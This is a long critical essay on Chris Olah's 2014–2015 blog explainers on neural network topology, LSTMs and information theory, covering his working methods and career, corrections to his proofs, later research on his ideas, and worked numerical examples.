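# Chris Olah's blog essays as models of explanatory writing in machine learning

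## Olah's blog and how its essays were made

Chris Olah is a Canadian researcher in machine learning, the branch of computer science in which a program gets its behaviour from examples instead of from rules written by a programmer. In 2014 and 2015 he published a series of illustrated essays on his personal website, colah.github.io, and several of them became standard introductions to parts of his field. Most of the essays are about neural networks, the kind of program behind modern image recognition, translation and chatbots. They are mainly explainers, essays written to explain an existing idea rather than report a new result.

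### A small neural network

A neural network takes in a list of numbers, and each layer uses simple arithmetic to turn the list it receives into another list. The last list is the network's answer. *Neural Networks, Manifolds, and Topology* (Olah, 2014) gives an example small enough to work by hand. The input is a single number, x, between −1 and 1. Numbers from −1/3 to 1/3 belong to class A, and numbers below −2/3 or above 2/3 belong to class B. The network has to tell the two classes apart.

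The simplest possible network multiplies x by one number (the weight), adds another (the bias), and answers "A" if the result is above zero. That amounts to a single cut on the number line, and a single cut fails here because B lies on both sides of A. The remedy is a layer of two units in front of the final step. Each unit takes a weighted sum of its inputs, adds a bias, and passes the result through a nonlinear function. Olah uses tanh, an S-shaped curve that squeezes any number into the range from −1 to 1. In his example one unit learns to switch on when x rises past −1/2 and the other when x rises past 1/2. Weights of 6, with biases of 3 and −3, would do it:

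| x | Class | First unit: tanh(6x + 3) | Second unit: tanh(6x − 3) | First minus second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.8 | B | −0.95 | −1.00 | 0.05 |
| −0.3 | A | 0.83 | −1.00 | 1.83 |
| 0.3 | A | 1.00 | −0.83 | 1.83 |
| 0.8 | B | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.05 |

The final step subtracts the second unit's output from the first's and returns "A" whenever the difference is above 1. Without the tanh, this step would only add up multiples of x and constants, which gives another multiple of x plus a constant, so the network could again make only a single cut.

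The layer turns each x into a pair of outputs, and these pairs are its representation of the data. Plotted on a plane, they trace a curve that runs along the bottom of a square and then up its right side. Class A lies near the corner of the square, where a straight line can separate it from the rest. Larger layers work the same way with longer lists of numbers. Such a layer is usually written tanh(Wx + b), where W is the table of its weights and b is the list of its biases.

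In practice, people train a network instead of picking its weights by hand. Training starts from arbitrary weights, runs examples with known answers through the network, measures the error, and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that reduces it. After many repetitions the weights work, but nothing in the procedure explains why. With two units, one can plot the representation, but most useful networks have far too many units for that. Olah took up this difficulty in a later essay, *Visualizing Representations*. In *Chris Olah on working at top AI labs without an undergrad degree*, a 2021 podcast interview by the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, he recalled being drawn to the subject because these systems did things that no one knew how to program, and no one knew what was going on inside them.

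### Olah's career

Olah has no university degree. He left the University of Toronto after his first year, and in 2012 he won a Thiel Fellowship, which gave him $100,000 to work on his own projects instead of studying. He spent about a year of the fellowship on 3D printers. Then Michael Nielsen, a physicist and science writer he knew in Toronto, began a seminar series to try out material for a textbook on neural networks, and Olah switched to that field. Olah told 80,000 Hours that Nielsen treated him more or less as a graduate student for six months or a year.

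He then visited research groups and gave talks. Yoshua Bengio, a leading neural network researcher in Montreal, accepted him for graduate study, but Olah did not go. After a talk at Google, the engineer Jeff Dean offered him an internship at Google Brain, the company's neural network research group, which then had about thirty people. The internship lasted two years and led to a permanent research job.

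His work since then has stayed close to the question that first interested him. Olah (2018), then a research scientist at Google, told a general audience in *Understanding the inner workings of neural networks* that nobody knew exactly how a network decides that a dog is a beagle. Later that year he moved to OpenAI to lead a team on interpretability, the study of what a trained neural network computes internally. He left at the end of 2020 and co-founded Anthropic, another AI company. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021), an Anthropic paper with Olah as its corresponding author, compares interpretability to reconstructing readable source code from a finished program.

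### The essays

The main essays of 2014 and 2015 are these:

- April 2014: *Neural Networks, Manifolds, and Topology* treats each layer as a stretching and squashing of space, and asks which sets of data a network with narrow layers cannot separate. Olah called it a developing research project, so it is only partly an explainer.
- July 2014: *Conv Nets: A Modular Perspective* introduces convolutional networks, which apply the same small group of units to every patch of an image.
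- July 2014: *Deep Learning, NLP, and Representations* shows how networks that handle language turn words into lists of numbers.
- October 2014: *Visualizing MNIST* uses a well-known collection of handwritten digits to compare ways of flattening data with hundreds of dimensions into a picture.
- January 2015: *Visualizing Representations* applies such pictures to the hidden layers of larger networks.
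- August 2015: *Understanding LSTM Networks* explains long short-term memory, or LSTM, a network for sequences such as sentences that carries a stored state from step to step.
- October 2015: *Visual Information Theory* derives the basic quantities of information theory, the mathematics of coding and uncertainty, from drawings of rectangles.

Other essays cover backpropagation (the method for working out how each weight contributes to the error), convolution as a mathematical operation, and the similarities between neural networks and functional programming. The essays on digits and on representations grew out of the 2014 topology essay, according to a comment Olah left on *Deep Learning Is Applied Topology* (2025), another writer's post based on that essay.

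### How Olah worked

Olah (2017) reported that most of the articles took between 50 and 200 hours to write. He gave this figure in the post announcing that he would stop writing about deep learning on the site and move to a new journal, Distill. He admitted that the standard had become a burden, because he felt unable to publish a thought without spending that much time on it.

Olah practised his explanation of LSTMs on two seminar series about neural networks before he wrote it down, and in *Visual Information Theory* he thanks his first two seminar groups for serving as "guinea pigs". Nielsen had prepared his textbook the same way, with Olah in the audience. Olah believes that experts explain badly because they have forgotten what it is like not to know the terms. Teaching a seminar helps with this because the group can stop the speaker when it gets lost.

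Specialists then read the drafts. Olah thanks six people in the topology essay, including Bengio, Nielsen and Dario Amodei, later a co-founder of Anthropic. In *Understanding LSTM Networks*, he thanks five Google colleagues, including Ilya Sutskever and Oriol Vinyals, and thanks Kyunghyun Cho in particular for corresponding with him about the diagrams. Cho was well placed to judge them because he had introduced the gated recurrent unit, a simplified relative of the LSTM that the essay also covers. Four readers of the information theory essay sent what Olah calls incredibly detailed comments, and nine more sent shorter ones.

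This was much more scrutiny than a blog post normally gets, and more than some papers get. But it was not peer review, because Olah chose the readers, several were friends or colleagues, and none could have stopped him from publishing.

Olah continued to correct his essays after publishing them. Readers of the topology essay could comment beside individual paragraphs, and he asked them to send fixes for typos, technical errors and unclear passages as pull requests (proposed edits that the owner can accept) on GitHub, a site for sharing code. At the end of the information theory essay, he thanks five readers who caught errors and omissions, and links to a feedback form meant to help him become a better writer.

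### Models and advantages

Olah openly credits the people he learned from. In the information theory essay he praises Nielsen's *Reinventing Explanation*, which tries several ways of explaining Simpson's paradox. In this paradox, one treatment can do better than another in mild cases and in severe cases, yet do worse overall. Olah then explains the same paradox with his own diagrams. He also admires the founding papers of information theory for being easy to read, and wonders whether the cause was the era, the absence of page limits or the culture of Bell Labs, where Claude Shannon wrote the first of them.

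Another example Olah has pointed to is the designer Bret Victor's "explorable explanations", documents in which readers change a number or drag part of a diagram and watch the rest respond. The figures in Olah's essays on topology, LSTMs and information theory, by contrast, are static images or animations. For an interactive version of the topology figures, he refers readers to a demonstration by Andrej Karpathy, another researcher with a popular blog.

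In 2017 Olah wrote that his main contribution to the research community was knowing how to draw in addition to understanding machine learning. In 2021 he told 80,000 Hours that he had been exceptional at neither, but that for a while he was very plausibly the best person in the world at the combination. He argues that schools and employers train people to excel at single, recognised skills, so useful pairs of skills attract much less competition.

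The drawing theory is probably partly right, but it underrates his ability in machine learning. Bengio offered him graduate study without a first degree, an offer that people who are merely competent in the field do not usually get. The theory also leaves out the hours and the rehearsals, which a writer with no talent for illustration could copy.

### Readership and reputation

By Olah's count, his articles had been read more than two million times by March 2017, and some had become standard references in university courses. In 2021 he estimated that the LSTM essay alone had been read several million times. He said it was the most widely read thing he had written, and that making it one second quicker to read would have saved a meaningful amount of human time. One second for each of a million readers is about 278 hours, more than he spent on a typical essay.

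Stanford's course CS379C keeps a copy of *Understanding LSTM Networks* among its resources, and a machine learning course at Northeastern University keeps the essay with its notes. No journal or conference published the essay, but Jay (2026), in *200亿美元…史上最贵AI自媒体*, an article for the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI, reports that it has more than 3,600 citations on Google Scholar. Jay says it succeeded because LSTMs were central to language processing at the time, their internal machinery put off many beginners, and Olah explained it with a few circuit-like drawings instead of many derivations.

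*A Topological Framework for Deep Learning* (2020), a research paper, credits Olah's topology essay with the earliest hints of its line of work that its authors know of. This credit is for a research idea and is little evidence of how well Olah explained it.

Olah's blog surely helped his career, but by his own account the offer from Google came after a talk, which followed months of close mentoring by Nielsen. Even so, a story spread online in late 2026 that a good blog had been enough to make his career without a degree. Jay retells it, along with Dean's recollection of having to explain to Google's internship staff that Olah was not a student and held a fellowship for leaving university.

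All of these figures measure demand for the essays, and demand has causes other than good teaching. Olah published on LSTMs just as many people needed to learn about them. An explanation that everybody links to also keeps gaining readers for that reason alone. Someone who liked the diagrams and closed the essay counts as one read, the same as someone who went on to build an LSTM. A researcher may cite the essay for a diagram, or to spare the reader a page of background. Testing whether people learn more from Olah than from a textbook chapter would require giving each to a different group of beginners and setting both groups the same problems. The seminars were the closest he came to that while writing, but they were rehearsals, with no comparison group and no test at the end.

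## The 2014 essay on neural networks and topology

*Neural Networks, Manifolds, and Topology* opens with two curves on a plane and a network that classifies points by which curve they belong to. Olah first shows a network with no hidden layers, meaning no layers between the input and the final step. It can only split the plane with a straight line, which can't separate these curves. With one hidden layer, the boundary bends and passes between them.

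Then he plots where the same network's hidden layer sends each input. In this picture the curves have changed shape and the boundary is straight. The final step can draw only straight lines, so the hidden layer moves the data to where a straight line can separate the curves. Someone who had seen only the first picture might think that the network had learned to draw bent lines. This is the best explanation in the essay. It uses two pictures and almost no mathematics, and it holds for networks of any size.

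### Layers as homeomorphisms

Olah next shows how the first picture turns into the second. In a layer tanh(Wx + b), W stretches, turns or slants the plane, then b shifts it, and finally tanh squeezes it. He animates these steps as one gradual motion. One animation shows four hidden layers pulling apart two slightly entangled spirals, and another shows a network failing to separate spirals that wind more tightly.

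In these animations the plane stretches and shrinks but never tears or folds. Topology is the branch of mathematics that studies what survives such treatment, for instance whether a shape is in one piece. Its basic notion is the homeomorphism, a continuous one-to-one map whose inverse is also continuous. Olah's theorem is that a layer with as many outputs as inputs is a homeomorphism onto its image (the set of outputs it can produce) whenever W is invertible. To prove it, one undoes the layer step by step:

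- Multiplying by W is continuous, and multiplying by W⁻¹ undoes it.
- Adding b is continuous, and subtracting b undoes it.
- The function tanh is continuous and always rising, so no two numbers share an output. Its inverse is continuous on the interval from −1 to 1.

The composition of three homeomorphisms is a homeomorphism, so each layer is one, and so is a stack of such layers. A layer is a homeomorphism only onto its image, because tanh never reaches 1 or −1. A two-unit layer, for example, maps the whole plane onto the inside of a square.

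A second theorem justifies the animations. If W contains a mirror reflection, gradual motion within the plane can't produce it without flattening the plane at some point. Olah removes the reflection by swapping two of the units, which doesn't change what the network can compute.

### The disc and the ring

In the main example, class A fills a disc of radius 1/3, and class B fills a ring around it, from radius 2/3 to radius 1. Olah claims no network, however deep, can separate them if all its layers have at most two units. His proof takes a few lines, and the second half is hard to follow without filling in a step. A fuller version for tanh layers follows.

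The centre of the disc belongs to A, and the circle of radius 5/6 around it lies in B. Suppose first that every W is invertible. The layers together are then a homeomorphism, so they map the circle to a closed loop and the centre to a point inside it. Any straight line with the whole loop on one side has everything inside the loop on that side too, so no line can separate the centre from all of B.

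If some W is singular, meaning not invertible, the centre still lies inside the loop when the data reach the first layer with a singular W. That layer flattens the plane, so all points on any line in a certain direction get the same output. The line in that direction through the centre's current position runs to infinity both ways, so it must cross the loop. At the crossing, a point of B gets the same output as the centre of A, and no later layer can separate them. The same argument applies to a layer with only one unit, which also flattens the plane.

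A third unit solves the problem because each unit can respond to one side of a line, and three lines can enclose a disc, but two cannot. An equilateral triangle drawn tightly around the disc just fits inside the ring, since its corners are exactly 2/3 from the centre, where the ring begins.

Olah also trained a network with one two-unit hidden layer on this data, and it still reached 80% accuracy. He does not give the mix of points, so it is unclear how good that is. If the points were spread evenly by area, five-sixths of them would lie in the ring, and a program that always answered "B" would score 83%. If the two classes had equal numbers of points, 80% would be well above chance. Either way, the theorem rules out only a perfect score. Olah points out later in the essay that a network could stretch the tangled part very thin and classify nearly everything else correctly. He suspects that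 this would be a dead end, but presents that as intuition.

Olah then turns to the earlier one-dimensional example, which has the same obstruction. If every layer has a single unit, the output can only rise or only fall as x increases, so the network cannot pick out the middle of the line, however many layers it has. Two units in one layer are enough, and steeper units than those in the earlier table leave a wider margin. For example, suppose the layer has two sigmoid units, which rise from 0 to 1 in an S-shape, with slope 20 and centres at −1/2 and 1/2. The first output minus the second is 0.97 at x = 1/3, the edge of A, and 0.03 at x = 2/3, where B begins.

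### Which networks the claim covers

Olah states the disc-and-ring claim for "a neural network", but his proof requires an activation function with an inverse. ReLU, already a standard choice for image recognition in 2014, leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns every negative number into zero, so it has no inverse. Olah excludes ReLU in a parenthesis in the first theorem but doesn't repeat the restriction when he states the disc-and-ring claim.

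The claim also holds for ReLU. In *On decision regions of narrow deep neural networks*, Beise, Dias Da Cruz and Schröder (2018) considered networks whose layers are no wider than their input. They proved that every connected piece of a decision region, the set of inputs that get a particular answer, extends to infinity. Such a network can't separate the disc from the ring, because a region that contains the disc and extends to infinity has to cross the ring. In their argument for ReLU, the layers amount to an invertible linear map while all the units are active. Once a unit's input falls below zero, lowering it further doesn't change the unit's output, so the network's input can keep moving in some direction without changing the answer.

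Johnson (2018), in *Deep, Skinny Neural Networks are not Universal Approximators*, proved a closely related theorem. He replaced the flat part of ReLU with a gentle slope, which makes the function invertible, and showed that the obstruction remains as the slope goes to zero. He also trained two networks on a disc-and-ring data set. With six two-unit layers, the boundary curled around the disc but left a gap that extra layers could only narrow. With a single three-unit layer, the boundary closed into a loop.

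The claim is false for other designs, such as residual networks (ResNets), in which each block adds its input to its output. Ren and Lim (2026), in *Low-dimensional topology of deep neural networks*, point out that such a block can compute x + 2·ReLU(−x), which equals the absolute value |x|. This folds the plane, which Olah's layers cannot do. Folding along both axes turns the disc into a quarter disc and the ring into a quarter ring. Each point's coordinates then add up to at most 0.47 in A and at least 0.67 in B, so a straight line separates the classes even though no layer has more than two units.

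ResNets came after the essay, but an exception to Olah's claim was already known in 2003. Johnson cites a result by Rojas that a chain of single units can separate any two discrete sets of points if each unit also receives the original input. Olah should have limited his claim to networks in which each layer receives input only from the layer before it.

### From toy examples to real data

Olah's case that topology matters for real data rests on the manifold hypothesis. A manifold is a smooth curve or surface, or its equivalent in more dimensions. The hypothesis is that natural data lie on or near manifolds with far fewer dimensions than the space in which we record them. A photograph with a million pixels is a point in a space of a million dimensions, but gradually dimming the light moves that point along a curve. If the hypothesis is right, a classifier has to separate tangled manifolds.

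Olah concedes that pictures of cats are unlikely to completely surround pictures of dogs. He thinks links are more plausible. For example, layers of three units cannot separate two rings that interlock in three dimensions. But even if natural data lie on manifolds, Olah offers no evidence that the manifolds are tangled. The problem also depends on the layers being narrow, and he says that wider ones would make his examples easy.

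In an aside, Olah notes that recognising an unknotted loop is in NP and mistakenly takes this as a bad sign for neural networks. NP is the class of problems for which a computer can quickly check a proof that the answer is yes. It includes very easy problems, such as deciding whether a number is even, so membership in NP is not evidence that a problem is hard.

The essay ends with experiments on a different final step. Olah had begun to think that requiring a flat boundary to separate the classes was too demanding, so he tried k-nearest neighbours, which labels a point by the labels of the closest known examples. In networks that misread 1% of handwritten digits, replacing the final step with this method lowered the error by 0.1 to 0.2 percentage points. But when he trained networks for nearest neighbours, the error was 4% to 5%. He reports both results and says that he had put little effort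 into tuning. The second result is awkward for his proposal, since the networks trained for the method did several times worse than those trained without it.

### Later research on the idea

In *Topology of Deep Neural Networks* (2020), Naitzat, Zhitnikov and Lim credited the essay with inspiring their work and measured what Olah had drawn. They built three artificial data sets with known shapes, including one of nine discs set into a larger disc with nine holes and another of nine pairs of interlocked rings. They trained at least thirty networks of each design until the networks made almost no errors, then estimated how many separate pieces and holes a class had after each layer.

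The number of pieces and holes fell steadily, usually to a single piece with no holes. It fell fastest with ReLU and slowest with tanh, and most of the change came in the later layers. Four real data sets showed the same pattern. For handwritten zeros, at the finest scale used, the count fell from 525 to 1 by the sixth layer with ReLU, but was still 9 after ten layers with tanh. Naitzat and colleagues suggest that ReLU, which Olah set aside in a parenthesis, works well because it is not a homeomorphism.

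The tanh results need explaining, since tanh cannot merge two separate pieces unless W has already done so. Naitzat and colleagues attribute the results to rounding, because a computer stores tanh of a large number as exactly 1, so different inputs can give the same output. Their method of measurement may also be responsible. It joins neighbouring points in a finite sample, so it can count nine discs as one piece when they are close together but not touching.

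Merging pieces is still easier than unlinking rings. Ren and Lim proved that three-unit layers cannot separate two interlocked rings if the activation function is monotonic, as tanh and ReLU are. They then trained three-unit networks on 6,000 points from two thickened rings, with thirty random starts for each depth. The best plain ReLU network reached 92.8% accuracy. ResNets reached 100% at every depth from three to eight layers, and so did some networks with GELU, an activation function that dips before it rises. The average accuracy of the plain ReLU networks fell from 84% with three layers to 50% with twenty, which is no better than guessing.

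The essay's theorem has developed into a sound account of what narrow networks can do, but there is still little evidence that it matters for real data. Ren and Lim looked for links between classes of small photographs after reducing the data from 3,072 dimensions to three. For deer and dogs, which appeared linked, the best result with an activation function that dips was 1.2 percentage points better than the best without one. For frogs and ships, which mostly did not appear linked, the gap was 0.1 points. They call this evidence correlational, and it is weak even as correlational evidence, because closed curves that interlock in three dimensions can always be separated in four or more.

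### Olah's reappraisal

In a May 2025 comment on *Deep Learning Is Applied Topology*, Olah wrote that he had tried very hard to understand networks through topology. He had found it useful in places, but after a decade he had not made much progress with it. Two other ideas had helped him more. One is that a network represents a concept as a direction in the space of its units' outputs, and a longer step in that direction means more of the concept. The other is the circuit, a group of such concepts and the connections between them.

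Topology would disappoint as a way to understand neural networks, for two reasons. It ignores size, distance and angle, all of which a network needs to tell a tabby from a tiger. The topological obstructions to separating classes also disappear in wide layers, and the networks that people most want to understand have layers thousands of units wide.

Some recent work suggests that straight directions are not enough either. *The World Inside Neural Networks*, a 2026 overview from the interpretability company Goodfire, collects cases in which networks represent concepts as curves. Language models, for example, arrange the months of the year in a circle. Goodfire's researchers also trained a small model to predict the next image of a car in a valley, and found that it represented the car's position along a curve. Moving the model's internal state along this curve made the car move smoothly in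 the predicted image, but moving the state in a straight line between two points on the curve garbled the image or made the car jump.

This counts against the simplest version of the view that Olah now prefers, although Goodfire also calls linear methods surprisingly powerful. It gives less support to the topological view, because topology treats a bent piece of string and a straight one as the same, and the bend is what made the difference in the experiment. The circle of months is a better case, since no homeomorphism turns a circle into a line segment. On the whole, the results support Olah's habit of plotting representations and looking at their shape more than they support his theorems about tangles.

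Olah's change of mind leaves most of the essay's teaching intact. The two pictures of the curves are as accurate as they were in 2014, and the disc-and-ring result is true for the networks his proof covers. He gave up the prediction that tangles like these would be a key to understanding real networks. A beginner has trouble telling the explanation from the prediction, because Olah illustrates both with the same kind of picture and chose two-dimensional examples in which topology decides the outcome. He called the post a developing research project only at the very end, and he published his later view in a comment on someone else's post, where few readers of the essay will see it.

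## The 2015 essays on LSTM networks and information theory

In 2021 Olah told 80,000 Hours that he was puzzled by how experts can work hard on an explanation that readers still struggle to follow. The experts then revise it and make it worse, even though it seems easier than ever to them. He hypothesised that experts forget two advantages they have over their readers. They already care about the subject, so they don't need a reason to push through the hard parts. They have also memorised the terms, while readers must hold each new one in working memory, which Olah, who said he was not a psychologist, put at about seven slots. Experts who respond to complaints by adding detail fill those slots faster.

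Olah's remedies are diagrams, annotated equations, reminders in the margin, fewer new terms, and an order that keeps related points close together. He also warns against simplifying an idea until the important part is missing. He gave this account six years after his essays on LSTMs and information theory. Both essays follow most of this advice, but the LSTM essay leaves out an important part of its subject.

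### One diagram, taken apart

An LSTM is a kind of recurrent network, which reads a sequence one item at a time. At each step, the network receives the new item and its own output from the previous step. In *Understanding LSTM Networks*, Olah first draws this as a loop, then unrolls the loop into a chain of identical copies of the network, one for each step.

Next he gives readers a reason to care. A network can predict the last word of "the clouds are in the sky" from the few words before it, but to predict the last word of "I grew up in France… I speak fluent French", it needs a word from much further back. Olah reports that simple recurrent networks could in theory make such connections but in practice don't seem to learn them.

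Olah then shows the inside of one copy of the network's repeating module, which has a single tanh layer in a simple recurrent network and four layers in an LSTM. He tells readers not to worry about the details yet and gives them a key to the symbols. After that he goes through the LSTM diagram piece by piece, fading out the rest and printing the equation for each piece beside it.

Olah starts with the cell state, a list of numbers that runs along the top of the diagram like a conveyor belt. Three gates control it. A gate is a layer whose outputs lie between 0 and 1, and multiplying a number by one of these outputs lets through all, some or none of it. The forget gate scales the old state. The input gate scales a list of candidate values, which the network then adds to the state. The output gate scales what the network passes on.

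In the equations below, vₜ is the previous output hₜ₋₁ joined to the new input xₜ, and σ is the sigmoid function. The last column shows how one step changes a single number in the state, starting from a value of 2.

| Part | Equation | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Forget gate | fₜ = σ(W₁vₜ + b₁) | 0.9 |
| Input gate | iₜ = σ(W₂vₜ + b₂) | 0.2 |
| Candidate | C̃ₜ = tanh(W₃vₜ + b₃) | −1 (rounded) |
| New state | Cₜ = fₜCₜ₋₁ + iₜC̃ₜ | 0.9 × 2 + 0.2 × (−1) = 1.6 |
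| Output gate | oₜ = σ(W₄vₜ + b₄) | 0.5 |
| Output | hₜ = oₜ tanh(Cₜ) | 0.5 × tanh(1.6) ≈ 0.46 |

The essay deserves its reputation for the way it presents these six lines. Readers who see them all at once have to keep six new symbols in mind. Olah introduces one or two at a time and keeps the others in a fixed place on the page, where readers can find them again.

To show what the gates are for, Olah supposes that the state holds the gender of the current subject, so that the network can choose the right pronoun. When a new subject appears, the forget gate drops the old gender and the input gate lets in the new one. This is a good example, but he never returns to the sentence about France that he used to motivate LSTMs. He could have explained it briefly. Some number in the state would change when the network read "France". The forget gate would then have to stay near 1 for that number,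 and the input gate near 0, until the network reached "fluent", when the output gate would let the number through.

### Why LSTMs are easier to train

After the French example, Olah writes "Thankfully, LSTMs don't have this problem!" but doesn't explain why. He cites a 1991 thesis in German and a 1994 paper to explain why simple recurrent networks do have it. His diagram can't provide the missing explanation, because it shows how a network computes an output, and the difficulty arises in training.

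Training adjusts each weight according to its gradient, which measures how much a small change in the weight would change the error. For a mistake at "French" to improve how the network handles "France", the state at the earlier word must still have a measurable effect on the state at the later one. That effect is a product of factors, one for each step between the words. In a simple network with one unit, each factor is the recurrent weight times the slope of tanh, which is never more than 1. If the factors average 0.75, about 6% of the effect remains after ten steps and less than a trillionth after a hundred. This shrinkage is called the vanishing gradient problem. Factors above 1 can make the gradient explode instead, but that is easier to handle because one can cap the gradient.

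An LSTM's new state is its old state times the forget gate, plus an addition. Along the direct path from one state to the next, the factor is therefore just the forget gate's value. At 0.99, about 0.37 of the gradient is left after 100 steps, which is plenty to learn from. At 0.9, only about 0.00003 is left. (The old state also affects the new one indirectly, through the output and the gates, and those paths have weights and slopes in them again.)

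LSTMs can avoid vanishing gradients, but only while their forget gates stay very close to 1. Olah makes a stronger claim, that remembering information for long periods is "practically their default behavior". But with small starting weights and a bias of zero, a forget gate starts at about 0.5, which leaves about a thousandth of the gradient after ten steps. In *An Empirical Exploration of Recurrent Network Architectures*, Jozefowicz, Zaremba and Sutskever (2015) found that adding a bias of 1 to the forget gate was enough to make the LSTM perform as well as the gated recurrent unit, its simpler relative. That bias raises the starting value to about 0.73, which leaves about 4% of the gradient after ten steps. Olah cites the paper for its search through more than ten thousand designs, and Sutskever commented on a draft of the essay, but the essay omits the advice about the bias, which would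 have been more useful to someone about to build an LSTM than the size of the search.

The remark about default behaviour is much truer of the original LSTM, which Sepp Hochreiter and Jürgen Schmidhuber published in 1997. It had no forget gate, so the factor on the direct path was exactly 1. Felix Gers, Schmidhuber and Fred Cummins added the gate in 2000 because the state could otherwise grow until the network broke down. This let the network clear its state, but the gradient was no longer perfectly preserved. Olah names Gers and Cummins in a footnote as contributors to the modern LSTM, but doesn't mention that the forget gate, the first gate in his walk-through, came three years after the design he cites. *minimal character based lstm implementation*, a programming tutorial that recommends his diagrams, also traces the standard design to the 1997 paper.

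### An explanation that derives the design

R2RT wrote the blog post *Written Memories* (2016) after learning that LSTMs worked but not why they were designed that way. The post begins with a proof that the effect of an early state in a simple tanh network fades exponentially if multiplying by the recurrent weights always shrinks a vector by at least some fixed proportion.

R2RT builds the LSTM from one principle, which is to write things down. A simple recurrent network recomputes its whole state at every step, which garbles old information. The LSTM instead keeps the existing state and adds changes to it. At the start of training these changes are random and would fill the state with noise, so the LSTM uses three gates to control what it writes, reads and forgets.

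A network with only these parts still tends to fail because nothing limits the size of the state. One remedy is to set the input gate to one minus the forget gate, which leads to the gated recurrent unit. The new state is then a weighted average of the old state and the candidate, so it can't grow without limit. Another remedy, which leads to the LSTM, is to apply tanh to the state whenever the network reads it, leaving the stored copy unchanged. Olah says only that this tanh pushes the values between −1 and 1, so it looks arbitrary in his essay.

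The two writers also draw different lessons from the same experiment, a 2015 comparison of eight LSTM variants by Klaus Greff and colleagues. Olah reports that popular variants were all about the same. R2RT points out that the worst variant often failed to train, and that it closely resembled the network with no limit on its state. Olah's summary is fair to the variants he describes, but it gives the impression that the details of an LSTM hardly matter.

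*Written Memories* is harder to read because R2RT expects readers to know backpropagation and linear algebra and to keep several half-finished designs in mind. Olah is still the better starting point for a beginner, but a beginner who reads only him will be able to draw an LSTM without knowing why it trains better than a simple network. Olah's worry about working memory doesn't excuse the omission, since a short paragraph on multiplying by 0.99 or 0.9 would have explained this with only one new term.

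Olah ends the essay by reporting a common opinion among researchers that the next big step would be attention, which lets a network pick out the relevant items from a larger collection. They were right. The transformer, introduced in 2017, relies on attention and has no recurrent loop, so information from "France" can reach "French" directly instead of passing through every word between them. Transformers replaced LSTMs in the leading language models within a few years and still dominate in 2026. LSTMs are still used for smaller jobs such as forecasting from sensor readings, and some recent language models combine attention with recurrent layers that have something like a forget gate.

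### Short codewords on a budget

In *Visual Information Theory*, Olah introduces the subject through the cost of sending messages. His imaginary friend Bob has moved to Australia, says only four words, and sends them in binary, for which Olah pays $5 per bit. If every word has a two-bit codeword, each word costs $10. But Bob mostly talks about dogs, so giving "dog" a shorter codeword saves money, even if rarer words then need longer ones. The essay also includes Bob's wife Alice, who prefers cats.

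| Word | Bob's frequency | Bob's codeword | Share of budget | Alice's frequency | Length in Alice's code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| dog | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 | 1/8 | 3 |
| cat | 1/4 | 10 | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1 |
| fish | 1/8 | 110 | 1/8 | 1/4 | 2 |
| bird | 1/8 | 111 | 1/8 | 1/8 | 3 |

With the new code, Bob's average is 1/2 × 1 + 1/4 × 2 + 1/8 × 3 + 1/8 × 3 = 1.75 bits, or $8.75 per word. Olah draws each word as a rectangle whose height is its frequency and whose width is the length of its codeword. The total area is the average length, so readers can see the saving.

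The budget explains why the codewords can't all be short. Bob sends his codewords with no gaps, so Olah requires that no codeword be the beginning of another. Once "0" is a codeword, no other codeword can start with 0, which rules out half of all possible codewords. A two-bit codeword uses up a quarter of them, and a codeword of length L uses up 1/2ᴸ. The shares can't add up to more than 1. Textbooks call this the Kraft inequality, but Olah never names it, so readers have no term to search for. He also doesn't mention the converse, that a suitable code exists for any set of whole-number lengths that fits the budget.

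Olah's reason for the rule that no codeword can be the beginning of another is slightly wrong. He says that if 0 and 01 are both codewords, the first codeword in 0100111 could be either. That depends on the other codewords. If the only other one is 11, the string can only be read as 01, 0, 01, 11, although the receiver has to look ahead to work this out. So a code can break the rule and still be unambiguous. Olah's conclusions still hold because Brockway McMillan proved in 1956 that the codeword lengths of every unambiguous code must satisfy the same limit as those of codes that follow the rule.

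In Bob's case, using two bits for every word gives each word a quarter of the space of possible codewords. Shortening "dog" to one bit takes up another quarter, and lengthening "fish" and "bird" to three bits frees an eighth each to make room. Shortening "dog" lowers the average length by half a bit and lengthening the other two raises it by a quarter of a bit, so the average falls from 2 bits to 1.75.

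Olah uses an exchange argument to prove that the best plan always gives each word a share of the budget equal to its frequency. Making a codeword slightly longer frees budget in proportion to its share and lengthens the average message in proportion to its frequency. If share and frequency are equal for every word, moving a little budget from one word to another leaves the average length almost unchanged. Under any other plan that uses the whole budget, some word has a share larger than its frequency and another has a share smaller than its frequency, so moving a little budget from the first to the second shortens the average.

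This is the best argument in the essay, but Olah calls it the hardest part and tells readers that they may skip it. He also switches from powers of 2 to powers of e partway through and explains the change only in a footnote. Yao Lirong, who posted an adaptation of *Visual Information Theory* in 2024, admitted to not understanding the proof. Yao is only one reader, but had enough background to cut parts of the essay as too obvious for computer scientists. A worked example of a trade in whole bits, like the one above, might have helped.

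A codeword of length L uses up 1/2ᴸ of the space of possible codewords. The average length is shortest when each word's share of that space equals its frequency, so a word with frequency p should get a codeword of length log₂(1/p). The average is then the sum of p log₂(1/p) over all the words, which is the entropy, and no code can have a shorter average. The ideal lengths needn't be whole numbers. If one event happens 71% of the time and another 29%, the entropy is about 0.87 bits, but a code that gives each event its own codeword has to use a full bit per event. Olah gives codewords to pairs of events instead, which lowers the average to about 0.9 bits per event, and longer groups bring it closer to the entropy.

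### Using the wrong code

Alice's own code also averages 1.75 bits per word. If Bob uses it, he needs 1/2 × 3 + 1/4 × 1 + 1/8 × 2 + 1/8 × 3 = 2.375 bits per word. If Alice uses Bob's code, she needs 1/8 × 1 + 1/2 × 2 + 1/4 × 3 + 1/8 × 3 = 2.25. The last two averages are cross-entropies, the average number of bits per word when messages from one source are sent with a code designed for another.

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is the part of the cross-entropy that comes from using the wrong code. For Bob it is 2.375 − 1.75 = 0.625 bits, and for Alice it is 2.25 − 1.75 = 0.5 bits. Comparing the codes word by word explains the difference. When Bob uses Alice's code, "dog" takes two extra bits, which adds a full bit to his average, while shorter codewords for "cat" and "fish" reduce it slightly. When Alice uses Bob's code, "cat" and "fish" each take one extra bit, and "dog", which she rarely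 says, takes two fewer.

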